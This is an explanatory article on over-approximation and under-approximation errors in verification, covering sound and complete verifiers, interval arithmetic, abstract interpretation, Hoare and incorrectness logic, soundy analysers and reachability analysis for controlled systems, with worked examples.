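# Over-approximation and under-approximation errors across AI safety methods

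## Two ways to be wrong about what a system can do

Over-approximation and under-approximation are the two basic errors in describing what a system can do. An over-approximation includes everything the system can do and possibly some things it cannot. An under-approximation includes only things the system can do, but possibly not all of them. Both terms come from program verification, the area of computer science concerned with proving software correct. The same errors occur wherever people try to establish that a system is safe without observing everything it could do, which is nearly always the case with AI systems.

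The *behaviour set* of a system is everything it can do under the stated conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it. This might be every speed curve a car can follow on a dry road for a cruise controller, or every reply to any prompt for a chatbot. A *specification* is an exact statement of which behaviours are acceptable. The system is safe relative to that specification if its behaviour set contains nothing the specification rules out.

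In *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, Patrick Cousot draws this as a chart. Each possible run of a program is a curve over time, and the erroneous states form a forbidden zone. Testing follows only some of the curves, so it can miss one that enters the zone. The alternative is to draw a band wide enough to hold every curve. If the band stays clear of the forbidden zone, so does every curve. If the band touches the zone, a real curve may touch it too, or the overlap may lie in a part of the band where no curve runs. Georgia Tech's lecture notes *Static Program Analysis* point out that someone reading the report of an overlap cannot tell which of the two has occurred.

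The lecture slides *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning* (Urban, 2025) give an everyday example of over-approximation. A shopper rounds four prices up to the next ten dollars and gets a total of $90, but the true total is $75.60. A shopper with $80 would therefore put something back unnecessarily. People still round up because it ensures that they never reach the till with more than they can pay for.

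A *verifier* is any procedure that takes a system and a specification and either declares the system safe or raises a warning. A *false alarm* is a warning about something safe, and a *miss* is a real danger that produces no warning. A *sound* verifier has no misses, so every system it declares safe is safe. A *complete* verifier has no false alarms, so it declares every safe system safe. A *counterexample* is a concrete input or run that breaks the specification, and it is *spurious* if it exists only in an approximation of the system.

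For a claim that something never happens, a verifier that checks an over-approximation is sound, because if a set containing every real behaviour contains no forbidden one, the system can't do anything forbidden. A verifier that checks an under-approximation is complete, because it checks only real behaviours, and a safe system has no forbidden ones.

Other authors use "sound" and "complete" differently, which causes confusion. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025), in *Static Program Analysis*, note that people call a verification tool sound when it misses no errors, but a testing tool sound when every error it reports is genuine, which is nearly the reverse. "Complete" also has another meaning. In lecture slides also titled *Static Program Analysis*, Møller uses it for an analysis that is as precise as its chosen descriptions permit, even if it still raises false alarms. From here on, both words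 describe verifiers and have only the senses defined earlier.

### One function, two wrong answers

For example, a very small system might take an input x between 0 and 1 and output f(x) = x − x². Its behaviour set is the set of values f can take. We can find this set exactly by completing the square, which gives f(x) = 1/4 − (x − 1/2)². The squared term lies between 0 and 1/4, so f ranges from 0 to 0.25, with its peak at x = 0.5.

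Now suppose nobody had spotted the algebra. One option is interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole ranges in place of single numbers. The rules for addition and subtraction are

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

and for a product one takes the smallest and largest of the four products of endpoints. Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta, in *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact*, describe the general recipe: break the formula into elementary operations and replace each one by its interval version. The result always encloses the true range. For f, the first term x lies in [0, 1], and x² also lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0], that is, [−1, 1].

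That is correct but eight times too wide. To reach the value 1, the first x would have to be 1 while the second x was 0. No input does that, since both are the same x, but the subtraction rule treats the two terms as if they varied independently. Specialists call this the dependency problem. How much it widens the result depends on how one writes the formula, since "expressions are not functions," as van Emden and Moa (2007) put it in *The Fundamental Theorems of Interval Analysis*. *Interval dependency*, a documentation page for the software library pyuncertainnumber, shows this with the same function. Writing it as x(1 − x) yields [0, 1], while completing the square, so that x appears only once, yields exactly [0, 0.25].

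Rewriting is not a general cure. Kosheleva and colleagues confirm that the interval result is exact whenever each variable occurs once, but they also prove that for the polynomial x₁³ − x₁x₂ no rewriting will ever make it exact. (Cutting the input interval into pieces and bounding each piece also tightens the result, at the price of more computation.)

The other option is to try some inputs. At x = 0, 0.2 and 0.9, the function gives 0, 0.16 and 0.09. The function actually produces these values, so together they form an under-approximation, and the largest is 0.16. The table compares the two methods on four claims. A claim counts as safe under the interval method if the upper bound of 1 is within the limit, and under sampling if none of the three values exceeds it.

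| Claim about f on [0, 1] | Truth | Interval arithmetic | Three samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| never exceeds 0.1 | false | warning, correct | warning, with x = 0.2 as counterexample |
| never exceeds 0.2 | false | warning, correct | declared safe: a miss |
| never exceeds 0.5 | true | warning: a false alarm | declared safe, correct |
| never exceeds 1 | true | declared safe, correct | declared safe, correct |

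In the interval column, the warnings at 0.2 and 0.5 are identical, although one is right and the other is wrong. The passes in the sampling column have the same problem. Each method has one output that amounts to proof. A claim is true if interval arithmetic marks it safe, and false if sampling finds a counterexample. An interval warning or a sampling pass is at best a hint.

Three samples are very few. The inputs that break the 0.2 limit run from about 0.28 to 0.72, or about 45% of the interval, so three points picked at random would all miss them only about one time in six, and twenty points would almost never do so. But dangerous inputs may take up much less of the space in other cases. Møller and Schwartzbach give a short C program with many memory errors, all in code that runs only if the argument count equals 42. Ordinary tests will not trigger these errors, and the standard compiler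 warnings don't detect them either.

Many descriptions are neither over-approximations nor under-approximations. A guess that f ranges over [0.1, 0.6], for example, includes impossible values and leaves out real ones, so neither a pass nor a warning based on it would prove anything.

### Why nobody simply computes the exact answer

Finding the exact behaviour set of f took two lines of algebra, but no algorithm can find the exact set for programs in general, however much work it does. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

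The argument relies on Alan Turing's 1937 proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Møller and Schwartzbach connect this to the question of whether a variable always keeps the same value. If an analyser could always answer that question, we could use it to decide whether any program M halts. We would write a new program that sets x to 17, runs M, and then sets x to 18 if M finishes. In this new program, x stays at 17 exactly when M never halts, so an analyser that could always answer the question about x would solve the halting problem. Therefore no such analyser can exist.

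An exact analyser is impossible even if it only has to deal with programs that always stop. Suppose a procedure P could decide, for any program that always stops, whether it can ever fail. Each program T has a companion program that runs T on T's own code for at most as many steps as the companion's input is long, and fails exactly when T outputs "yes" within that time. The companion always stops, and it can never fail exactly when T never outputs "yes" on its own code. One could therefore use P to write a program M that, given the code of any program T, outputs "yes" exactly when T does not output "yes" on its own code. When M is run on its own code, it outputs "yes" if and only if it does not, which is a contradiction, so P cannot exist.

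The difficulty arises even in simple programs. Suppose a program reads three integers and prints "true" if their cubes add up to 42. Nobody knew whether it could ever print "true" from 1954 until 2019, when a search that used more than a million hours of computing found three such integers. Every test anybody ran before then would have wrongly suggested that it couldn't.

Rice's theorem rules out a single automatic procedure that is right about all programs, but it allows exact answers about particular ones. Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation* that every automatic tool must therefore fail on some programs, and that toolmakers can choose whether it fails by never finishing, by being unsound or by being incomplete. Miné's course slides, *Introduction*, describe two other options. Toolmakers can give up full automation and let a person guide the proof, or give up generality and handle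 only a restricted class of programs.

The theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. A neural network on a digital chip has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle one could check them all, but in practice there are far too many. Even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, allows about 10^1888 different inputs. Some methods give exact answers for finite systems of moderate size without checking each case separately. Cousot and Cousot (2002), in *On Abstraction in Software Verification*, reported that one such method, which uses a logic solver to search for violations, stopped working beyond a few thousand yes-or-no variables. Solvers have improved enormously since 2002, but the systems people want to check have grown enormously too.

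### Calculating with descriptions

If we can't compute the exact set, the next best option is an enclosing set that a computer can handle. Cousot and Cousot (1977) presented the general theory for building one in *Abstract interpretation*. Abstract interpretation means running a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves.

The simplest descriptions record only a number's sign, which is negative, zero, positive or unknown. A negative times a negative is positive, and a positive plus a positive is positive. A positive plus a negative could have any sign, so the result is unknown. If a program reads two negative numbers a and b and computes a·b + 1, the product is positive and 1 is positive, so the output is positive. This proof takes two steps and covers infinitely many pairs of inputs, which no amount of testing could do. Other descriptions prove other properties. With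 "even", "odd" and "unknown", the Georgia Tech notes show that (16y + 3)(2x + 1) is odd for all whole numbers x and y. The term 16y is always even, so 16y + 3 is odd. Likewise, 2x + 1 is odd, and the product of two odd numbers is odd.

The method is sound because each rule must guarantee that whenever the actual numbers going into an operation fit their descriptions, the actual result fits the description the rule produces. If every rule does this, any chain of rules does too, so nobody needs a new proof for each program. Where the descriptions do not determine which branch a program takes, the analysis follows both and merges the results.

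Intervals are a richer set of descriptions than signs, and the calculation that gave [−1, 1] was already a small abstract interpretation. Intervals also show how the method handles loops. Suppose a program sets x to 0 and adds 1 as long as x is below 100. The analysis first finds x in [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2]. To avoid raising the upper bound one step at a time, perhaps forever, it replaces that bound with infinity, which is called widening. It can then use the loop's condition to bring the bound back down. For this kind of loop, Cousot and Cousot find that x lies between 0 and 100 during the loop and equals exactly 100 at the end.

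Sign analysis sometimes misses an obvious answer. If x is positive, x + (−x) is 0, but the rules combine a positive with a negative and return "unknown". This is the dependency problem again, since the rule for addition doesn't take into account that both terms came from the same x. Finer descriptions would include that information, but they take more computation. Cousot and Cousot observe that an analyser meant to handle every program in a language will always raise false alarms on some program. Analysers for a narrow family of programs can do much better. Cousot mentions some in industrial use that produce very few false alarms or none on the programs they target, and Urban lists aviation, space, nuclear and automotive software among the fields where such analysis is now a routine part of development.

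### Soundness is easy, and so is completeness

A verifier is sound if it never declares a dangerous system safe, so a verifier that declares nothing safe is trivially sound. It uses the largest over-approximation, which assumes the system could do anything. A complete verifier declares every safe system safe. Declaring everything safe meets this definition, but it also certifies every dangerous system. This verifier uses the empty under-approximation, which contains no observed behavior.

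Suppose 10 of 100 systems are dangerous. A verifier that rejects every system produces 90 false alarms and no misses, while one that approves every system produces 10 misses and no false alarms. Neither examines the systems. A buyer therefore learns very little from the label "sound" alone, and also needs to know how many safe systems the tool can certify. Møller and Schwartzbach make the same point about an analyser that answers "yes" or "maybe". Always answering "maybe" is trivially correct, and the engineering challenge is to answer "yes" as often as possible with a reasonable amount of computation. A bound can fail in the same way if it is true but excludes nothing.

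Most working tools fall between these two extremes. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by program analysis researchers, observes that practical whole-program analysis tools commonly treat soundness as an engineering choice. They cover most of a programming language carefully but skip a few features that would produce too many false alarms. According to the manifesto, hardly anyone outside a small group of experts realises this, so people may mistake a clean report from such a tool for a proof.

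## Why the direction of error depends on the claim

The *Workshop on the Evaluation of Software Defect Detection Tools* (2005) opened with a discussion of soundness. The two papers under discussion used the word in the opposite senses that Møller and Schwartzbach distinguish, and a tool that is sound in one sense usually isn't in the other. In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues call a bug detector sound if it finds every error of a certain class. In *The soundness of bugs is what matters*, as summarized by Reid (2020), Patrice Godefroid wanted tools to find "sound bugs", meaning bugs that can actually occur.

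Both papers use "sound" correctly under the definition Smaragdakis gives in *From Soundiness to Soundness*: an analysis is sound if whatever it claims is true. A sound tool therefore has no misses if its claim is "this program has no bugs", and no false alarms if its claim is "this is a bug". Smaragdakis adds that the claim often exists only in the user's mind. Given a list of ten warnings, one user may conclude that all ten bugs are real, and another that the program has no other bugs.

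### One analysis, two sets

The function f(x) = x − x² from the previous section shows the reversal. Its true values fill the range from 0 to 0.25, but interval arithmetic gives the larger range from −1 to 1. The safe limits, meaning those that f never exceeds, are all the numbers from 0.25 upwards, but interval arithmetic certifies only those from 1 upwards. The same calculation therefore makes the set of values too large and the set of safe limits too small. The three samples produce the opposite errors. They give too few values of f, and they pass every limit from 0.16 upwards, including those below 0.25, which f exceeds.

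A verifier that checks an over-approximation of a system's possible behaviours certifies only safe systems, but it may also reject some safe ones. The certified systems are therefore an under-approximation of the safe systems, and the rejected systems are an over-approximation of the dangerous ones. Calling a method "over-approximate" is ambiguous unless the set being approximated is named.

Smaragdakis sums up the reversal as "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". A sound verifier never certifies an unsafe program, so treating each refusal as a bug report produces a report for every unsafe program and for some safe ones. A tool that reports only real bugs is a sound bug finder, but treating the absence of a report as a certificate of safety makes it a complete and usually unsound verifier.

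The blog post *A sound bug finder is an unsound correctness prover* (2014) applies this to type checkers, which many compilers use to rule out certain errors before a program runs. A type checker rejects any program it cannot prove free of these errors, so it sometimes rejects a program that would have run correctly. These rejections don't make it unsound as a verifier, but programmers mostly use it to find bugs, and a bug finder is unsound if it reports bugs that don't exist.

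### Hoare logic and incorrectness logic

Two systems of logic make the contrast exact. Tony Hoare published the older one in 1969, and Peter O'Hearn presented its counterpart, incorrectness logic, in 2019. Both use statements with three parts: a condition P on the state before a program runs, the program C, and a condition Q on the state afterwards. A state consists of the values of all the variables. If post(C, P) is the set of all states in which C can end after starting in a state that satisfies P, the two kinds of statement are

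- Hoare logic, {P} C {Q}: post(C, P) ⊆ Q, so every reachable result lies in the stated set.
- Incorrectness logic, [P] C [Q]: Q ⊆ post(C, P), so every stated result is reachable.

Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, use the one-line program "if x is even, set y to 42" as an example. If y starts at 0 and x can be any whole number, the program ends either with x even and y = 42, or with x odd and y = 0.

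| Condition before | Stated result | Hoare logic | Incorrectness logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | y = 0 or y = 42 | true | false: x = 1, y = 42 never occurs |
| y = 0 | y = 42 and x is even | false: x = 1 gives y = 0 | true |
| y = 0 and x is even | y = 42 | true | false: x = 1, y = 42 never occurs |
| y = 0 and x is even | y = 42 and x is even | true | true |

In the third row, "y = 42" puts no condition on x, so it also describes the state x = 1, y = 42, which no run produces. This is easy to miss because the program does set y to 42 there. In the last row, the stated set is exactly the reachable one, so both statements hold.

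Each logic leads to a different error when used to draw conclusions it doesn't support. Suppose the specification forbids ending with y = 42 while x is odd. The program obeys it, but the true Hoare statement in the first row allows a violation, so a verifier relying on it would raise a false alarm. Suppose instead that y must always end at 42. The program breaks this rule for every odd x, but the true incorrectness statement in the second row contains no violation, so anyone who assumed it covered every possible outcome would miss the bug.

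The proof rules therefore always allow one to enlarge Q in Hoare logic and to shrink it in incorrectness logic. In practice, according to a slide by O'Hearn that Bruni and Gori reproduce, someone proving correctness may forget details along a path through the program but must cover all the paths, while someone proving incorrectness must keep the details but may forget whole paths. For example, suppose a loop adds 1 to x any number of times, starting from 0, and the program then fails if x is 242. To prove that it can fail, one only has to follow the run with 242 rounds. Being able to ignore the other paths is a large part of why bug finders can handle very large programs.

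An incorrectness statement can also refute a Hoare statement. In the example, [y = 0] C [y = 0 and x is odd] is true, so the program can end with y = 0, which disproves {y = 0} C {y = 42}. More generally, a true incorrectness statement refutes a Hoare statement with the same P if at least one state lies in the incorrectness result but outside the Hoare result.

### Logics that cover both

Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva (2023), in *Outcome Logic*, argue that incorrectness logic combines two ideas that should be separate: that a result really occurs, and that the description leaves out other results. Their example is a program that requests memory and writes 1 into it. The request sometimes fails, which crashes the program. The strongest result Hoare logic can prove is "the program ends normally or crashes", which would also be true of a program that never crashed. Outcome logic replaces this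 "or" with a connective, written ⊕, which requires both outcomes to occur. An outcome can be left out by replacing it with a condition that anything satisfies. "Crash ⊕ anything" then means that a crash can happen, whatever else may happen.

They also discuss a function that shuffles a list. A correct shuffle can produce every ordering of the list and nothing else. Incorrectness logic can express that every ordering is possible, Hoare logic can express that nothing else is, and outcome logic can express both in one statement. Under-approximation is therefore useful both for finding bugs and for proving that a system can do what it should. A shuffle can also be wrong in two ways, because some ordering may never come up or the output may sometimes not be an ordering of the list. Incorrectness logic can prove only that the output is sometimes not an ordering.

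In a later article under the same title, Zilberstein (2024) objects to earlier attempts to join Hoare logic and incorrectness logic directly. A proof in such a system must over-approximate and under-approximate the same set at once, so it has the weaknesses of both. Li, Zilberstein and Silva (2024), in *Total Outcome Logic*, add statements about whether a program ever stops, and show that the extended logic covers an existing classification of 16 program logics. Other researchers prefer to combine separate logics. *U-Turn* (2025) pairs incorrectness logic, which finds reachable errors, with a logic that works backwards from an error to the starting states that can cause it.

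In *Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation*, Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues use one small set of reachable values both to prove a claim and to disprove another. Their example program starts with x at 1 or 999 and repeatedly either subtracts 1, if x is above 0, or adds 1, if x is below 1,000. Their logic derives that 0, 2 and 1,000 are reachable. It also guarantees that the smallest interval containing these three numbers, [0, 1000], contains every value the program can reach. This proves that x never exceeds 1,000. Because 0 is reachable, the claim that x never falls below 100 is false.

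However, the interval calculation must be exact at every step on the inputs in question, and it often isn't. In *Analyzing Program Analyses*, Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato give a loop that starts with x = 9 and subtracts 2 as long as x is positive. It passes through 7, 5, 3 and 1 and ends at −1. The interval [−1, 9] also includes the values in between, so the analysis concludes that x ends somewhere from −1 to 0. If the loop subtracts 1 instead, there are no gaps and the answer is exact. Giacobazzi et al. suggest ranking an alarm lower when one can't prove that the analysis was exact for that program.

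### Bias, error rates and caution

Statistical bias is the average error of an estimate. A kitchen scale that reads 2 grams too high on average, with errors of up to 5 grams around that average, is biased upwards, but some of its readings are too low. The scale therefore doesn't over-approximate weight, because an over-approximation is never too low. An unbiased estimate proves neither an upper nor a lower bound.

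The error rates of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, describe a particular population of cases. If a classifier catches all 1,000 dangerous cases in a test, its measured miss rate is zero, but it may still miss the next one. Soundness rules out any miss, but it doesn't limit false alarms. Course slides from the University of Washington accordingly list precision and recall, two common measures of a classifier's accuracy, separately from soundness and completeness.

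"Conservative" is even less clear, because it can describe either a low or a high estimate. An engineer makes conservative assumptions about a bridge by using a low figure for its strength and a high figure for its traffic. A scientist's "conservative estimate" of what an AI model can do might be a low figure that the evidence clearly supports, while a safety officer's might be a high figure that allows for abilities nobody has seen yet.

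### Methods that err both ways

Many useful tools offer neither guarantee. Coverity has sold a bug finder since 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* explains that the tool's developers wanted to find as many serious bugs as possible with as few false reports as possible. The tool skipped code that caused trouble, sometimes whole files, so it missed bugs, and it also raised false alarms. The developers called it unsound because it didn't prove the absence of errors. *A sound bug finder is an unsound correctness prover* points out that a bug finder is unsound only if it reports bugs that don't exist, so the developers gave the wrong reason.

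Learned classifiers also err in both directions, and people can often construct inputs that fool them. Designers can trade misses against false alarms by moving a threshold, but neither of the classifier's answers is a proof, wherever the threshold is set.

A theorem can support a tool even if the tool errs in both directions. Facebook's RacerD looks for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it. Developers at Facebook have fixed more than 2,500 races that it found, but it misses some races and occasionally reports one that can't happen. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, 2018) proves that a modified version never raises a false alarm, assuming that no function calls itself and that the program chooses its branches arbitrarily, without testing any condition.

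Real programs test conditions to choose a branch, so treating every branch as possible adds behaviours, which is an over-approximation. The modified tool reports only races that occur in this enlarged program but may miss some of them, which is an under-approximation. If a real program relies on a condition to prevent a race, the tool may still raise a false alarm, but Facebook's engineers said that most of their product code doesn't work that way. In tests on real projects, the modified version issued between 10% and 57% fewer reports than the original. Gorogiannis and a colleague had also tried two additions to make RacerD miss fewer races, but neither was put into use because of the extra false alarms.

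### Guarantees with a stated probability

A probability can describe a system or the method used to check it. "This program returns 0 with probability one half" describes the program, and a proof of it is as certain as any other proof. Zilberstein's version of outcome logic can express such statements by giving each outcome a weight. In "We are 95% confident that the program rarely fails", the 95% describes the method, which sometimes gives the wrong answer.

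The same test can err in opposite directions on two different quantities. Suppose a tester runs a system on 300 randomly chosen inputs and sees no failure. If 1% or more of all inputs caused a failure, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs cause a failure. The 300 runs under-approximate the system's set of possible behaviours, but the 1% is an upper bound on the failure rate, so it overestimates that rate unless the tester was unlucky. The test does not support the claim that the system never fails, and even the 1% bound holds only if the inputs in use resemble those in the test.

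### The dispute over soundy analysers

*In Defense of Soundiness* introduced the word "soundy" for otherwise sound analysers that deliberately skip a few difficult language features. One such feature is JavaScript's eval, a command that runs text as code. A sound analyser that can't determine what the text will be must assume that it could do anything. The paper argues that such assumptions make the results too vague to use and often too large to compute. It adds that many users, such as programmers who want their editor to complete a line of code, can accept an occasional miss.

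The manifesto itself supplies much of the case against skipping language features. Few large JavaScript programs avoid eval, so "sound except for eval" may exclude nearly every program that matters. Reflection lets a Java program look up and run its own parts by name, and ignoring it would leave most of the code in some large programs unexamined. The manifesto therefore asks researchers to list what they skip and to compare their results with how programs behave when run.

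Safety engineers have stricter rules. Chapman, in *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*, quotes the aviation standard DO-333, under which an analysis counts as formal only if it never declares a false property true. Such an analysis can still rely on assumptions. Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?* notes that sound tools usually report their assumptions so that engineers can check them by other means. Smaragdakis suggests another option, staying fully sound but accepting answers about only part of the program. One such analysis bounded the possible values of about 40% of the variables in realistic Java programs and made no claim about the rest.

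Xie and colleagues think the choice depends on missed bugs, computation and the user's time. They expect sound tools to be the better choice where soundness takes little extra computation or user time, or where one missed bug could be catastrophic. The value of a soundy tool depends largely on whether its users can check for the features it skips. A clean report is as good as one from a sound tool if the program uses none of those features, but it is only weak evidence if nobody has checked.

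### Four questions to ask of any method

Four questions settle which way a method errs:

1. What does the method approximate?
2. What claim does the user want to make?
3. Which of its answers can the user trust?
4. Under which assumptions?

The table answers them for five of the methods above.

| Method | Approximates | Claim | Trustworthy answer | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic on f | the values of f, from above | f never exceeds a limit | a pass | x lies between 0 and 1 |
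| Three samples of f | the values of f, from below | f can exceed a limit | an input that does so | the computed values are accurate |
| Modified RacerD | the races in a program with arbitrary branching, from below | this race can happen | a warning | no function calls itself, and no condition prevents the race |
| Soundy analyser | behaviours that don't involve the skipped features, from above | the program has no bug of a given kind | a pass | the program doesn't use the skipped features |
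| 300 random tests | the share of inputs that cause a failure, from above | the share is below 1% | a pass, with 95% confidence | the tester picks inputs independently, and they resemble those in use |

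## Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis bounds where a moving system can go. Such a system usually has a controller, for example a small neural network that steers a spacecraft. At regular intervals the controller reads the *state*, a list of numbers such as position and velocity, and picks an action, which changes the state it reads next. Each simulation covers one starting state, but a real spacecraft may start anywhere within some range, and small disturbances alter its path. Reachability analysis calculates with the whole range at once, much as interval arithmetic did for f(x) = x − x².

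*Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) defines the reachable set at a given time as all the states the system can be in at that time, starting from any allowed state and under any allowed disturbance. For many kinds of systems, as with programs, no algorithm can decide whether a given state belongs to this set, so most tools over-approximate it.

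### One step at a time

A typical tool works in a loop:

1. Take a set that contains every allowed starting state.
2. Bound the actions the controller might choose anywhere in that set. For a neural network, this means bounding its output over a whole range of inputs.
3. Apply the equations of motion to every state in the set, with every action and disturbance within the bounds, and enclose the results in a simple shape.
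4. Compare this shape with the unsafe states. If they overlap, raise a warning. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the new shape, until the time limit.

As in abstract interpretation, the whole chain is sound because each step is sound. The proof is about the equations, so it applies to the physical system only to the extent that the equations describe that system correctly.

The system must also not hit anything between two steps. Althoff and colleagues describe a standard way to cover this interval for linear equations, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables and disturbances. The tool takes the smallest set without dents or holes that contains both the starting set and the set one step later, then enlarges it a little because the paths between them may curve outside it. Shorter steps need less enlargement and so should give a tighter result, but whether they do depends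 on the shape.

### Boxes and the wrapping effect

The simplest enclosing shape is a box, which gives each variable its own range. Boxes take little memory, but they fit badly around tilted shapes. The misfit can grow at every step, which is called the *wrapping effect*.

The over-approximation caused by enclosing states in a box is easiest to see with a rotation. For example, when a weight oscillates on a frictionless spring, its position and velocity, plotted against each other in suitable units, trace a circle. Suppose the starting set is the square with corners at (±1, ±1), and each step rotates it by 45 degrees about the origin. A point (x, y) moves to ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2). The corner (1, 1) moves to (0, √2), and the square becomes a diamond with its tips on the axes. The smallest upright box around the diamond runs from −√2 to √2 in both directions. It is √2 times as wide as the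 original square, and its corners contain states that the system can't reach.

The next step rotates the whole box, including those corners, and the tool draws a new box around the result. The width grows by a factor of √2 again, to 4, although the true set is now the original square. After eight steps, the rotations add up to a full turn and every state is back where it began. The true set is 2 wide, but the box is 2 × (√2)⁸ = 32 wide and covers 256 times the true area. *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* uses the same rotation to show that the excess can grow exponentially.

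Shorter steps make this over-approximation worse. Each time the box turns by θ degrees, for θ up to 90, enclosing it in a new upright box multiplies the width by cos θ + sin θ. A full turn leaves the box about 72 times too wide if taken in 16 steps, and about 480 times too wide if taken in 360. Althoff and colleagues note that once a tool simplifies its sets at every step, taking more and shorter steps generally no longer reduces the error.

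The cause is again the dependency problem. In the diamond, x can be large only where y is close to 0, but a box bounds x and y separately.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps that link. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, called generators, and contains every point of the form

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with each weight α between −1 and 1.

The starting square is a zonotope centred at the origin with generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). To rotate it, the tool rotates the two generators, which gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The rotated generators describe the diamond exactly, with no box around it. After eight steps the generators are (1, 0) and (0, 1) again, and the excess is zero. This works because rotating a weighted sum of vectors gives the same point as rotating each vector and adding the results with the same weights. Each weight also affects both coordinates,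 so x and y stay linked.

Disturbances add new generators at each step, so the list keeps growing. Tools often cap its length by replacing some generators with a simpler enclosure, which brings back the wrapping effect. Althoff and colleagues describe a way to avoid this for linear systems whose equations don't change over time. The state after k steps is the starting state, moved k times, plus the sum of the disturbances, each moved once for every step after it. The tool can therefore track the moved start and the moved disturbance separately and keep a running total of the moved disturbances. It adds to this total but never moves it, so the error from simplifying the total can't grow in later steps.

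### Taylor models

Most real equations of motion are nonlinear, and their reachable sets are curved. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1 and the system moves to the state (x, x²). The reachable states then form an arc of a parabola. Boxes and zonotopes are convex, so they contain the straight line between any two of their points. Any convex set that contains the arc must therefore also contain (0, 1), the midpoint between the arc's ends at (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The system cannot reach (0, 1), because x = 0 leads to (0, 0).

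A *Taylor model* is a polynomial plus a small interval, called the remainder, that contains the polynomial's error. The polynomial (x, x²) with a remainder of zero describes the arc exactly. For sin x between −1 and 1, the polynomial x − x³/6 is off by less than 0.0084, so adding the interval [−0.0084, 0.0084] gives a sound enclosure. When the exact solution of an equation is unknown, the tool picks a candidate remainder and tests it by substituting the polynomial plus the candidate into the equation and integrating. If the resulting remainder lies inside the candidate, the candidate was large enough. Otherwise, the tool tests a larger one.

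The following table is based on a longer comparison by Althoff and colleagues. "Exact" means the result is again a shape of the same kind, with nothing added.

| Operation | Box | Zonotope | Taylor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate, stretch or shear a set | enclosure only | exact | exact if the remainder is a single point |
| Add every disturbance in a second set | exact | exact | exact |
| Square variables or multiply them together | enclosure only | enclosure only | exact if the remainder is a single point |
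| Intersect two sets | exact | enclosure only | enclosure only |

The remainder of a Taylor model is itself a box, so rotating it causes wrapping as before, though usually on a much smaller scale.

Boxes do better in the last row, which matters for some controllers, such as decision trees. A decision tree picks an action by comparing single variables with thresholds, so it cuts the state space parallel to the axes. Cutting a box this way gives two boxes, but the pieces of a zonotope are generally not zonotopes. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) verify decision trees on two standard control tasks. They use boxes for balancing a pole on a cart, where the tree switches actions often, and zonotopes for driving a car out of a valley, where position and velocity affect each other strongly.

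If a shape fits too loosely, a tool can also cut the starting set into pieces, as with the input interval of f. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) notes that boxes often need this. The computation soon grows large, since cutting each of four variables into ten parts makes 10,000 pieces. The paper proposes a zonotope that can bend, because its generators may be multiplied by products of weights such as α₁³α₂. This zonotope has a second list of ordinary generators, on which calculations are fast but often give only an enclosure.

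### Simulation and inner approximations

A simulation follows one path from one starting state, so a collection of simulations under-approximates the reachable set and can miss rare failures. One of the pole-balancing trees that König and colleagues tested had an average score close to the maximum, but it let the pole fall or the cart leave the track in 12 of 100 million sampled starts. A thousand test runs would have had about a one in 8,000 chance of including such a failure.

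A simulated failure doesn't quite prove that a system is unsafe, because the computer solves the equations of motion only approximately. If a simulated run breaks the specification, the verification tool CORA therefore repeats that run with reachability analysis, which computes a thin tube guaranteed to contain the true path. If the tube leaves the safe region, the true path does too.

An *inner approximation* is a region in which the system can reach every state, whereas simulations give only isolated points. Suppose a one-dimensional system starts between 0 and 1, and a tool shows that the start at 0 ends up between 2.9 and 3.1 and the start at 1 between 4.9 and 5.1. The end state varies continuously with the start, so some start must lead to each value between 3.1 and 4.9. With more variables, a tool can enclose the end states of the starting set's entire boundary, as *Inner-approximate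 Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) does. If there are no disturbances, paths never merge, so the boundary of the starting set becomes the boundary of the reachable set, and everything that the enclosure surrounds is reachable.

An inner approximation can prove that a system can reach an unsafe state. It also shows how loose an outer enclosure could be, because the true boundary lies between the two.

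### Working backwards

A tool can also start from a target, such as an obstacle, and work out which states lead there. Because of disturbances, several states may be able to follow a given state y. If next(y) is the set of these successors, a target X has two different sets of predecessors:

- The *may set* contains every y for which next(y) ∩ X is not empty, so the system may enter X.
- The *must set* contains every y for which next(y) ⊆ X, so the system is certain to enter X.

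Suppose a cart moves 1 metre forward in each step, give or take 0.2 metres, and the target lies between 5 and 6 metres. The may set, the positions from which the cart could land in the target after one step, runs from 3.8 to 5.2 metres. The must set, the positions from which it is certain to do so, runs from 4.2 to 4.8 metres.

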